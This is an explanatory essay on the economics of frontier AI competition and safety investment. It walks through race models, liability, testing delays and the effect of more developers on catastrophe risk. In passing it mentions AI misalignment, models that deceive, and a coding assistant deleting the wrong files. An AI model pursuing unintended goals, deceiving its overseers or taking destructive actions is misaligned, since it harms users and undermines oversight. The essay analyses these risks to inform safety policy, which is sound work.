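# Whether More Competition Among Frontier AI Developers Lowers or Raises Safety Investment

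## What counts as competition and as safety investment

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. These companies compete for customers, staff and capital. Their safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time they put into preventing harm from their models. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how competition affects this investment.

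One view treats the competition as a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that a company under pressure to be first will move resources away from safety, and that its rivals will then do the same to keep up. The other view treats AI like ordinary products, where customers prefer safe products and will pay more for them, so a company with a safer product takes sales from its rivals. Economists also expect firms that are level with their rivals to innovate harder to get ahead (the escape-competition effect), and safety may be one of the things they improve.

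Recent economic models support both sides. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. These results are compatible because the models cover different situations. The first covers firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most cognitive work at or above the human level, at the risk of a catastrophe. The second covers businesses that rent a language model from a supplier, such as travel agencies with a chatbot, and leaves out catastrophe. The typical harm there is a chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.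 Whether competition raises safety investment therefore depends on how both terms are defined.

### Four things called "more competition"

More competition most simply means **more rivals**, but new rivals differ in what they add to the industry. A large technology company brings chips and money, whereas a start-up that hires away another developer's researchers mostly divides existing resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analyse fragmentation, the division of a fixed pool of resources among more developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that each additional developer brings its own computing power.

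A **smaller lead** is different from a larger number of rivals. The lead is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next one, in capability or time. A developer can be two years ahead of ten rivals, or level with its only rival. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finish line, a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The basic race model formalizes this intuition.

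Competition also grows fiercer with a **larger prize for finishing first**. Gan's model has separate parameters for the size of the prize and for how much the date of arrival determines who gets it. In its illustrative setting, a developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are tied. This falls between a winner-take-all contest, in which the leader is certain to win, and a lottery, in which arriving earlier doesn't improve a developer's chances, however large the prize.

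Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI: early users generate data that improve the product, a strong internal model speeds up work on its successor, and customers who have built their routines around one assistant find it hard to switch. But latecomers can borrow the leader's research and watch how the market and regulators respond before they commit. Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may outweigh those of being first, which would make a race to the bottom on safety less likely.

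**Easier copying** is the most awkward of the four because it changes the other three at once. A developer makes copying easier when it publishes its methods or releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. New rivals can then enter and followers can catch up sooner, both of which look like more competition. But the reward for being first shrinks because nobody keeps an advantage for long. Gan analyzes the limiting case, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so there is no reward for speed. In practice, developers release their work late and leave things out, so being first still brings some reward. A government could claim to promote competition by breaking up a large developer or by making it share its findings, but the two policies could have opposite effects on safety.

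### Four kinds of safety investment

Whether a market pays for a safety measure depends largely on who gains from it and whether the buyer can see it.

**Product reliability** does best on both counts. Language models sometimes state invented things as fact, and a model that did so less often would be worth more to nearly every customer, which would also benefit its developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that this kind of safety work is hard to separate from improving the product, and expects fierce competition to lead developers to fund a good deal of it.

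Customers see reliability only in part, though, because they can notice wrong answers in daily use but cannot inspect the neural network. In an experiment described in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants decided whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They relied on the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common. Even partial disclosure steered them away from the bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits to address a similar problem. Businesses and government agencies could use one shared assessment instead of each attempting its own, and a developer with a good result could use it to win contracts.

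**Safeguards against misuse** include training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. Customers tend to notice these safeguards when they get in the way, such as when the model refuses a harmless request.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the drivers who had chosen the car. In an AI example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the price of the model does not reflect the harm to the victim.

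Liability law can make a developer pay for part of the harm its system causes. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an unsafe system does harm *D* to society and the developer pays *L*, so the externality is *D* − *L*. The ideal liability is less than the full harm because the developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its product either. With a single developer, private and social interests align when *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the customers' benefit from a safe system divided by the developer's profit. If customers gain as much as the developer earns, this liability is half the harm.

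**Research on keeping control of advanced systems** deals with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) stresses that this can happen even when everyone involved means well. Good research of this kind benefits everyone, including people who never use AI. Customers can hardly see this research, since the failure it guards against may never have occurred.

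Such research is close to a public good, which people can use without using it up and which is hard to keep others from using. Once a developer publishes a way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use the method without having paid to develop it. Trout expects too little of this research to be done, both because rivals share the benefit and because protection against rare and uncertain disasters brings no dependable commercial advantage. In support, Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question also mentioned biased AI as an example, the total stayed the same but fewer chose "much more". That fits the idea that catastrophic risks get the least attention, though a survey of what experts want does not measure what developers spend.

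Even a developer that worries about catastrophe out of self-interest will give the risk too little weight. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out the future profits of all developers, no matter which one caused it. With three equal developers, each considers only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the group. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It does not include harm to people outside the industry.

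**Delay for testing** is an investment of time that may not appear in a safety budget. In a model by Choi and colleagues, a developer either releases its system at once or spends a period testing it. The test never gives a false alarm on a safe system, and it catches an unsafe one with some fixed probability. If a system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and the test catches half of all unsafe systems, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11 percent. The developer loses a period's revenue, and perhaps its place in the market, while users and the public get the protection. Customers see the later release date but don't see the accident that testing prevented.

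Delay is also the choice through which rivals affect each other most directly. Suppose two developers can each test for six months or for two, and both would prefer that they each test for six. If one tests for six months, the other can release early and take most of the customers. If one tests for two, the other loses customers by waiting. Both therefore test for two months. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Even if both developers understand that they would be better off testing for six months, neither can bring that about alone. If an early release won no customers, they could settle on six months.

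### Spending, share, speed and risk

People who say that a developer has "increased its safety investment" may mean the amount it spends or the share of its budget. Neither determines how fast the developer moves or how much danger results. A hypothetical developer shows how these four quantities need not change together.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $10 billion | $40 billion |
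| Safety spending | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Safety share of budget | 10% | 5% |
| Spending on capability | $9 billion | $38 billion |
| Capability dollars per safety dollar | 9 | 19 |
| Chance of a serious accident | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Safety spending has doubled, its share has halved, and the risk has roughly doubled. The risk in the last row is based on the assumption that each dollar of capability spending per dollar of safety spending adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident. If the amount of safety work needed instead stayed the same however capable the models became, the second billion dollars of safety spending would make the developer safer. Much of the disagreement over whether developers spend enough on safety is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

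A developer may also respond to better safety by going faster, which complicates the comparison. Gan models three developers that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The starting scenario is deliberately grave, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and 5 percent of computing power going to safety. Raising that share to 25 percent for every developer lowers the chance to about 54 percent. Meanwhile, the developers increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which offsets part of the gain. The size of this reaction may be overstated, because Gan's developers earn nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by leaving them with no computing power, while real companies depend on that revenue.

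In Gan's model, slower development reduces risk only because safety researchers keep learning during the extra months. When Gan removes that learning, slower development increases risk, because a hazardous system is in use for longer and no one understands it any better.

### The market at the end of 2026

Anthropic leads on publicly available models, with OpenAI and Google as its main rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368, on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight (downloadable) model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts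 the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The lag varies by skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer one in cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore has several strong rivals, and open-weight developers match its public releases within months. The lead that matters most for a race to build more advanced systems is harder to observe, because developers may hold stronger models that they have not released.

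## The basic race model: why a narrow lead makes developers cut safety

Teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely by racing each other. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of how this happens, and many later models extend it.

### The rules of the race

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, made up of its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's AI is used, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

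Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity" towards the winner. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Enmity measures how much a team loses by coming second instead of winning, as a share of the difference in value between winning and a disaster. Suppose a developer values winning at $100 billion, coming second at nothing and a disaster at minus $900 billion. Coming second would leave it $100 billion worse off than winning, and a disaster would leave it $1,000 billion worse off, so its enmity is 0.1. If it thought a disaster was no worse than coming second, its enmity would be 1, even if it felt friendly towards its rivals.

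Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart, and the weaker one can rarely catch up by dropping its precautions. If µ is 0.1, the more reckless team will usually win.

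### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is just under *s* − Δ, because that is its chance of a safe win. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back when

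(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

Take a leader with capability 0.8 and a second team with 0.6, at enmity 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.5, and the second team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. The second team would accept a roughly one-in-ten chance of a safe win because losing is worth nothing at enmity 1. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2. To match the leader's score, the second team would now have to drop every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, the leader could choose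 a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 percent.

When enmity and µ are both 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average probability of disaster is 1 minus the average lead. Placing *n* teams at random on a line from 0 to 1 cuts the line into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the lead is one of those pieces, so its average is 1/(*n* + 1). The average probability of disaster is therefore 2/3 with two teams, 3/4 with three and 5/6 with five. The paper's general formula for this case, 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), gives the same values.

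In this model, additional teams raise the risk only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of the second team chooses the same safety level whether there are two teams or twelve.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers know much more, at least about one another's public models.

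Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Take two teams at enmity 1, each with a safety level of 0.5. With no information, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to about 60 percent but lower its chance of winning safely from 25 to 24 percent, so it has no reason to cut. Now suppose both learn that one is 0.1 ahead. The trailing team will certainly lose if it stays at 0.5 and certainly win if it goes just below 0.4, so the cut now raises its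 chance of a safe win from zero to almost 40 percent. The leader then has to cut too, and the cutting stops only when the leader's safety level reaches 0.1.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. At enmity 1, it sets its safety level to its capability divided by the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is then most likely when the winner is weak, which can happen only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, disaster can also be likely with two strong teams if their capabilities are close. The difference in risk is large when capability matters a lot. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ at 10, the probability of disaster is about 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

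At lower enmity, full information can be safer than partial information (right-hand columns of the table). A team that knows only its own capability may cut safety because it doesn't realize it is far ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race and finds that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads largely decide who wins.

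### When adding teams changes little or lowers risk

Adding teams matters less when the field is already crowded or the race is already very dangerous. With public capabilities and both enmity and µ at 1, going from five teams to ten raises the probability of disaster from 83 to 91 percent. If µ is 0.1, going from two teams to five raises the probability from 97 to 98 percent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, teams that know nothing choose complete safety whether there are two of them or five, as long as µ is at least five times the enmity. This is an exception to their statement that extra teams always increase the danger when teams know nothing.

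More teams can even make the race safer if each knows only its own capability. At enmity 0.5 and µ at 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to just over 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five is seldom weak. The effect reverses when µ is below about 3.8. It also reverses when capabilities are public. With the same enmity and µ, going from two teams to five then raises the probability from 10 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer merging teams to splitting them. Splitting a team would help only in unusual conditions, and only if the two halves no longer knew each other's capabilities.

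### One winner and one prize

Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their conclusions conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. The assumption that the highest score always wins contributes most to the danger in this model.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, compares this assumption to a cliff: a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so that extra work on capability raises a developer's chance of winning only gradually. It then derives a rule for two rivals. A developer gains by moving resources from safety to capability only if

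(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if its rival wins).

Suppose each rival has a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI if it wins, and values the other's safe AI half as much as its own, so the relative loss is 0.5. Suppose moving some researchers off safety work would raise a developer's chance of winning to 52 percent, a relative rise of 4 percent. If its chance of building a safe AI would drop to 79 percent, the ratio of the relative drop in safety to the relative rise in winning is about 0.3. This is below 0.5, so the developer should move them. If that chance would drop to 78 percent, the ratio is about 0.6, and the developer should leave them where they are. Some pressure to cut safety remains, but it no longer grows without limit as the rivals draw level.

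A careful rival can remove the pressure to cut safety. If the rival's AI would very probably be safe and a developer's own would not, the developer is better off losing, even at moderate enmity. A reckless rival adds pressure. In a simplified version of this case, which a commenter on the post corrected, even a developer that doesn't mind who wins should cut its own safety if its chance of winning starts below one in four, to keep a more dangerous AI from arriving first. This doesn't happen in the original model, because every team can choose complete safety when enmity is 0 and capabilities are public.

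Another commenter thought that most of the bad incentives come from the money and influence developers earn with each slightly stronger system. On this view, the race has hundreds of rounds, and each one rewards spending on capability. A gradual contest for the final prize would not remove those rewards.

The assumption of a single prize is also open to doubt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that nobody may be able to monopolise advanced AI if several developers reach it at about the same time, or if methods spread through espionage and independent discovery. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even the winner of a race to AGI may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Both points lower enmity in the model. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that if the final breakthrough does bring everything to one winner, the spread of methods before then makes every current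 lead less secure. Leaders would then have narrower leads and just as much to lose. The speed at which today's developers catch up with each other is therefore reassuring only if a developer that comes second still does reasonably well.

Developers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's gains go to causes that the loser also values. If two firms with enmity 1 each pledge half the prize, and value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep, their effective enmity falls to about 0.63. With public capabilities and µ at 1, this lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 49 percent. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the others have to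 trust a suddenly very powerful winner to keep it.

### No customers, no law and no second thoughts

Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, so a team in their model has no sales to lose by being unsafe. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the paper by Askell and colleagues, raised this early on in remarks published with *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on a book by Bostrom. He suggested that firms might invest a lot in safety out of self-interest if consumers rewarded ethical companies. For that to happen, customers would have to be able to tell which company was safer.

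The model also leaves out regulation, which could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.5 on every team, with public capabilities and with enmity and µ at 1. The second team could no longer threaten to go below 0.5, so the leader could choose 0.5 plus its lead, up to complete safety. The probability of disaster would fall from 67 to 21 percent with two teams, and from 83 to 34 percent with five. Even a leader already above the minimum could choose more safety, because its rival could not undercut it as far. The regulator would need to measure safety and punish violations before the race ended, since fines would do little good after a catastrophe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

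Teams in the model choose a safety level once and keep it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a 2017 forum discussion of the paper, objected that a developer's effort could rise sharply if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous, and so doubted that teams become less safe when they learn more about their own progress. Such a discovery might well slow a developer down, but teams in the model already know how much danger comes with each safety level and learn only how capable they are.

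In the model, the teams also cannot agree that nobody should build the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### When safety work also improves the product

The model assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Brundage questioned this assumption too, pointing out that safety and capability might support each other, particularly in systems that work closely with people over long periods. For example, a coding assistant that often deletes the wrong files is unsafe and hard to sell, so its developer can fix that fault without falling behind.

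Researchers call the performance a model loses to a safety measure an alignment tax or safety tax, and recent work suggests that it varies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, finds that safety training can affect reasoning and usefulness under particular methods and tests. It advises measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which developers add synthetic text to the data a model first learns from. The method requires no new algorithms and appears to impose only a small tax on general capabilities.

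Reducing how much safety slows a team has a large effect in the race model. If complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, a leader with the same lead can choose twice the safety level. For two teams with publicly known capabilities, and with enmity and µ both at 1, the probability of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent, the same drop that halving enmity would produce. If precautions made a team faster, every team would choose complete safety.

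Most developers are probably somewhere in between. Some precautions help their work enough to make up for the time they take, and others don't. Precautions that don't slow a team down work like the legal minimum above, because no team gains by dropping them. If they take every team to a safety level of 0.5, the probability of disaster with two teams is again 21 percent. The remaining danger comes from teams cutting the precautions that do slow them down, such as long testing before release, and a narrow lead gives them more reason to do so. Evidence that one safety method slows developers very little therefore weakens the race argument without refuting it.

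The idea that developers trade safety directly against performance also fits some developers better than others, depending on how they make decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* applies it to a reasonable but rushed developer that weighs how much usefulness it would lose by taking each precaution. Better capability research can make such a developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety. The same piece describes the idea as a poor guide when a precaution's adoption depends mainly on political feasibility. The developer may then skip a precaution that would barely reduce usefulness, or adopt one that would reduce it substantially because enough people insist on it.

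Making safety easier may reduce the danger by less than the race model predicts, because developers can use the effort they save to go faster, as they do in Gan's model. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing an online model of the trade-off between safety and performance, likewise concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that finds an easier precaution can only become safer or improve its position in a single race. It cannot start a more dangerous project that would have been too risky with the old precautions.

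## Models in which more developers share one risk of catastrophe

In the basic race model, extra teams raise the risk mainly by narrowing the gap in ability between the best two. Several newer models assume instead that all developers start out equally capable and that a catastrophe ruins all of them, no matter who causes it. In these models, the number of developers changes how each one behaves.

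### How dividing resources shifts them to speed

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. If the firm does get there first, its safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely, but that spending also slows its progress. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

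A simplified race with the same basic features shows why. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Each developer's chance of finishing in a given month is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources that went to speed, so a winner that spent a quarter of its resources on speed creates a 25 percent risk. If the winner avoids a catastrophe, it gains 100 and the others gain nothing. If a catastrophe occurs, every developer loses 100. Developers discount future gains and losses by 5 percent a year. If they all spent everything on speed, the race would last four months on average.

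With the same total resources in every row, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Developers | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Average time to AGI | Expected result for each developer when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.4 years | +85 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.6 years | +19 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 6 | 29% | 1.1 years | −17 |

A single developer loses little by waiting, so it spends almost everything on safety. Once a second developer enters, waiting gives the rival a chance to take the prize first. A developer's precautions also help only if it wins, since otherwise the rival's precautions decide the outcome. With six developers, each expects its precautions to matter in one race out of six, so it loses less by dropping some of them.

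### Why developers race at a loss

In the last row of the table, each of the six developers expects a net loss from the race, but would do worse by quitting. Each has a one-in-six share of a 71 percent chance of safe AGI, which is worth 12, and faces a 29 percent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 29. If one developer quit and the other five carried on as before, it would still face the expected loss of 29 but would give up the expected gain of 12.

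Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they race even though the expected value is negative. In an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. In the simplified race, the critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize's value to a developer's loss from a catastrophe. It is three when the prize and the loss are equal, and five when the loss is a third of the prize's value.

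*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for a race to AGI and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". Firms in this region deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that holds its fire can expect to avoid destruction, but a developer that holds back has no such protection if its rival goes ahead. Unlike the catastrophe, legal liability falls only on the responsible developer, and the paper argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

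Racing at a loss may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on development. They may also want regulation for selfish reasons. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's point that an industry-wide rule relieves each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

### When extra resources make the race safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, but if there are more, it raises that risk.

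The simplified race behaves the same way. If every developer gets ten times the resources, the chance of catastrophe falls from 23 to 21 percent with two developers, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 27 to 29 percent with six. Extra resources make the race end sooner. With two developers, the end is on average good for both, so each can be more careful and accept a greater chance that its rival wins. With six, the end is on average bad for each developer unless it wins, so an earlier end makes winning more urgent.

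A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and capability. In the simplified race, the effect of such support is small compared with the effect of the number of developers, which suggests that most of the policy's benefit would come from limiting competitors. In the model, a cautious public AI project also helps in some circumstances, because private firms respond to it by becoming more careful.

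### When two developers are the worst case

Polborn, the third of the economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, a race between two developers is the most reckless, and further rivals make it safer.

In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe. The least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. A developer that is more careful than its rivals becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all of them settle on the same level of restraint. The developer that most wants to win determines how low that level is.

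Suppose the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, but a developer whose technology is 1 percent stronger has about 35 percent better odds of winning. Polborn's formula then gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If a 1 percent advantage improves the odds by only 3 percent, the chance falls from 7 percent with two developers to 3 percent with ten. These figures are for the safest stable outcomes. In every case, all the developers could instead drop every restriction, because a developer that holds back alone protects nobody.

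The two results differ because the models assume different sources of danger. In the simplified race above, a developer that cuts precautions makes a catastrophe more likely only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than its rivals raises the risk whether it wins or not, and it bears the full loss however many others suffer too. More rivals only reduce the chance that going further wins the prize. Polborn's result therefore fits dangers that arise while several companies have powerful systems in use, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result fits a danger that comes with the first AGI.

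### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan studies how fast equal developers would advance AI. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

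Gan measures the benefit of waiting one more month by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole takeoff period. A benefit of 1 percent means that this sum falls by 0.01. A developer waits another month only if the benefit reaches a minimum, which Gan calls its hurdle. With three developers, the hurdle is calculated as follows.

A delay must first make up for discounting. Profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25 percent less, so a month of delay has to remove at least that much hazard. Under a common rule that binds every developer to the same research share, this is the only condition, because all the developers arrive later together and one of them still wins the prize.

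Each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard, so a month must remove three times as much hazard before a developer finds it worthwhile. This hazard externality raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.

The remaining 7.5 percentage points of the hurdle come from the contest for the prize. A month's delay lowers a developer's odds against each rival by about 7.5 percent. Half of the industry's future value depends on who wins, so the delay reduces the developer's expected earnings by 2.5 percent. The developer counts only a third of the hazard, so this loss is also tripled in calculating the hurdle. The full hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

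For *N* developers, the formula is

racing hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's future value.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan compares the race with a common rule by removing the two causes of the difference between them. In one variant, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help a developer win. In another, each developer takes into account all of the hazard its own research creates.

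| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, each developer counts its full hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even these tiny research shares can amount to a lot of computing power, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than a developer's entire computing power at the start. But 69 months is a long wait, and if a common rule is allowed to delay arrival by no more than a year, the best possible result is a 30-month takeoff period with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

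The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that takes all of it into account.

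Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the race. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. At this lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does, so the evidence that the contest is the main cause depends on how dangerous the technology is.

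### More developers, one careful developer and open publication

In the main version of Gan's model, each extra developer raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The share of computing power used for research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, the most a developer can spend after setting aside 5 percent for safety. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent.

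That version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. Gan also models the case in which each new developer adds its own danger. The hurdle then peaks at three developers and falls slightly with a fourth, because each has a smaller chance at the prize. Developers may slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because more of them are creating danger.

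One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut to 10 percent by one developer achieves only a slightly larger share of the benefit of a common limit, lowering the risk to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made the cut.

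Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. They expect rivals to respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a developer keeps when it loses, and by speeding up if it is less. With three developers the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio Gan uses, so a very small cut would have no effect on rivals. With four developers the threshold is 8, and the same prize would lead rivals to speed up.

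In Gan's model, full open publication would slow the industry to the pace a common rule would set, because it removes both the hazard externality and the reward for getting ahead. Each developer's research would move the whole industry forward, so with three developers, each would get a third of the usual gain in time for itself and bear a third of the usual hazard. The gain and the hazard would then balance as they do for the industry as a whole. The model leaves out the fact that foreign rivals could also read what domestic developers publish.

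### Gan's verdict on the White House Accord

Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not slow the race, because it leaves each signatory free to choose its speed. Each developer would still face a hurdle of 8.3 percent, even if the Accord's controls were compulsory. A voluntary promise to go slower would not last, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

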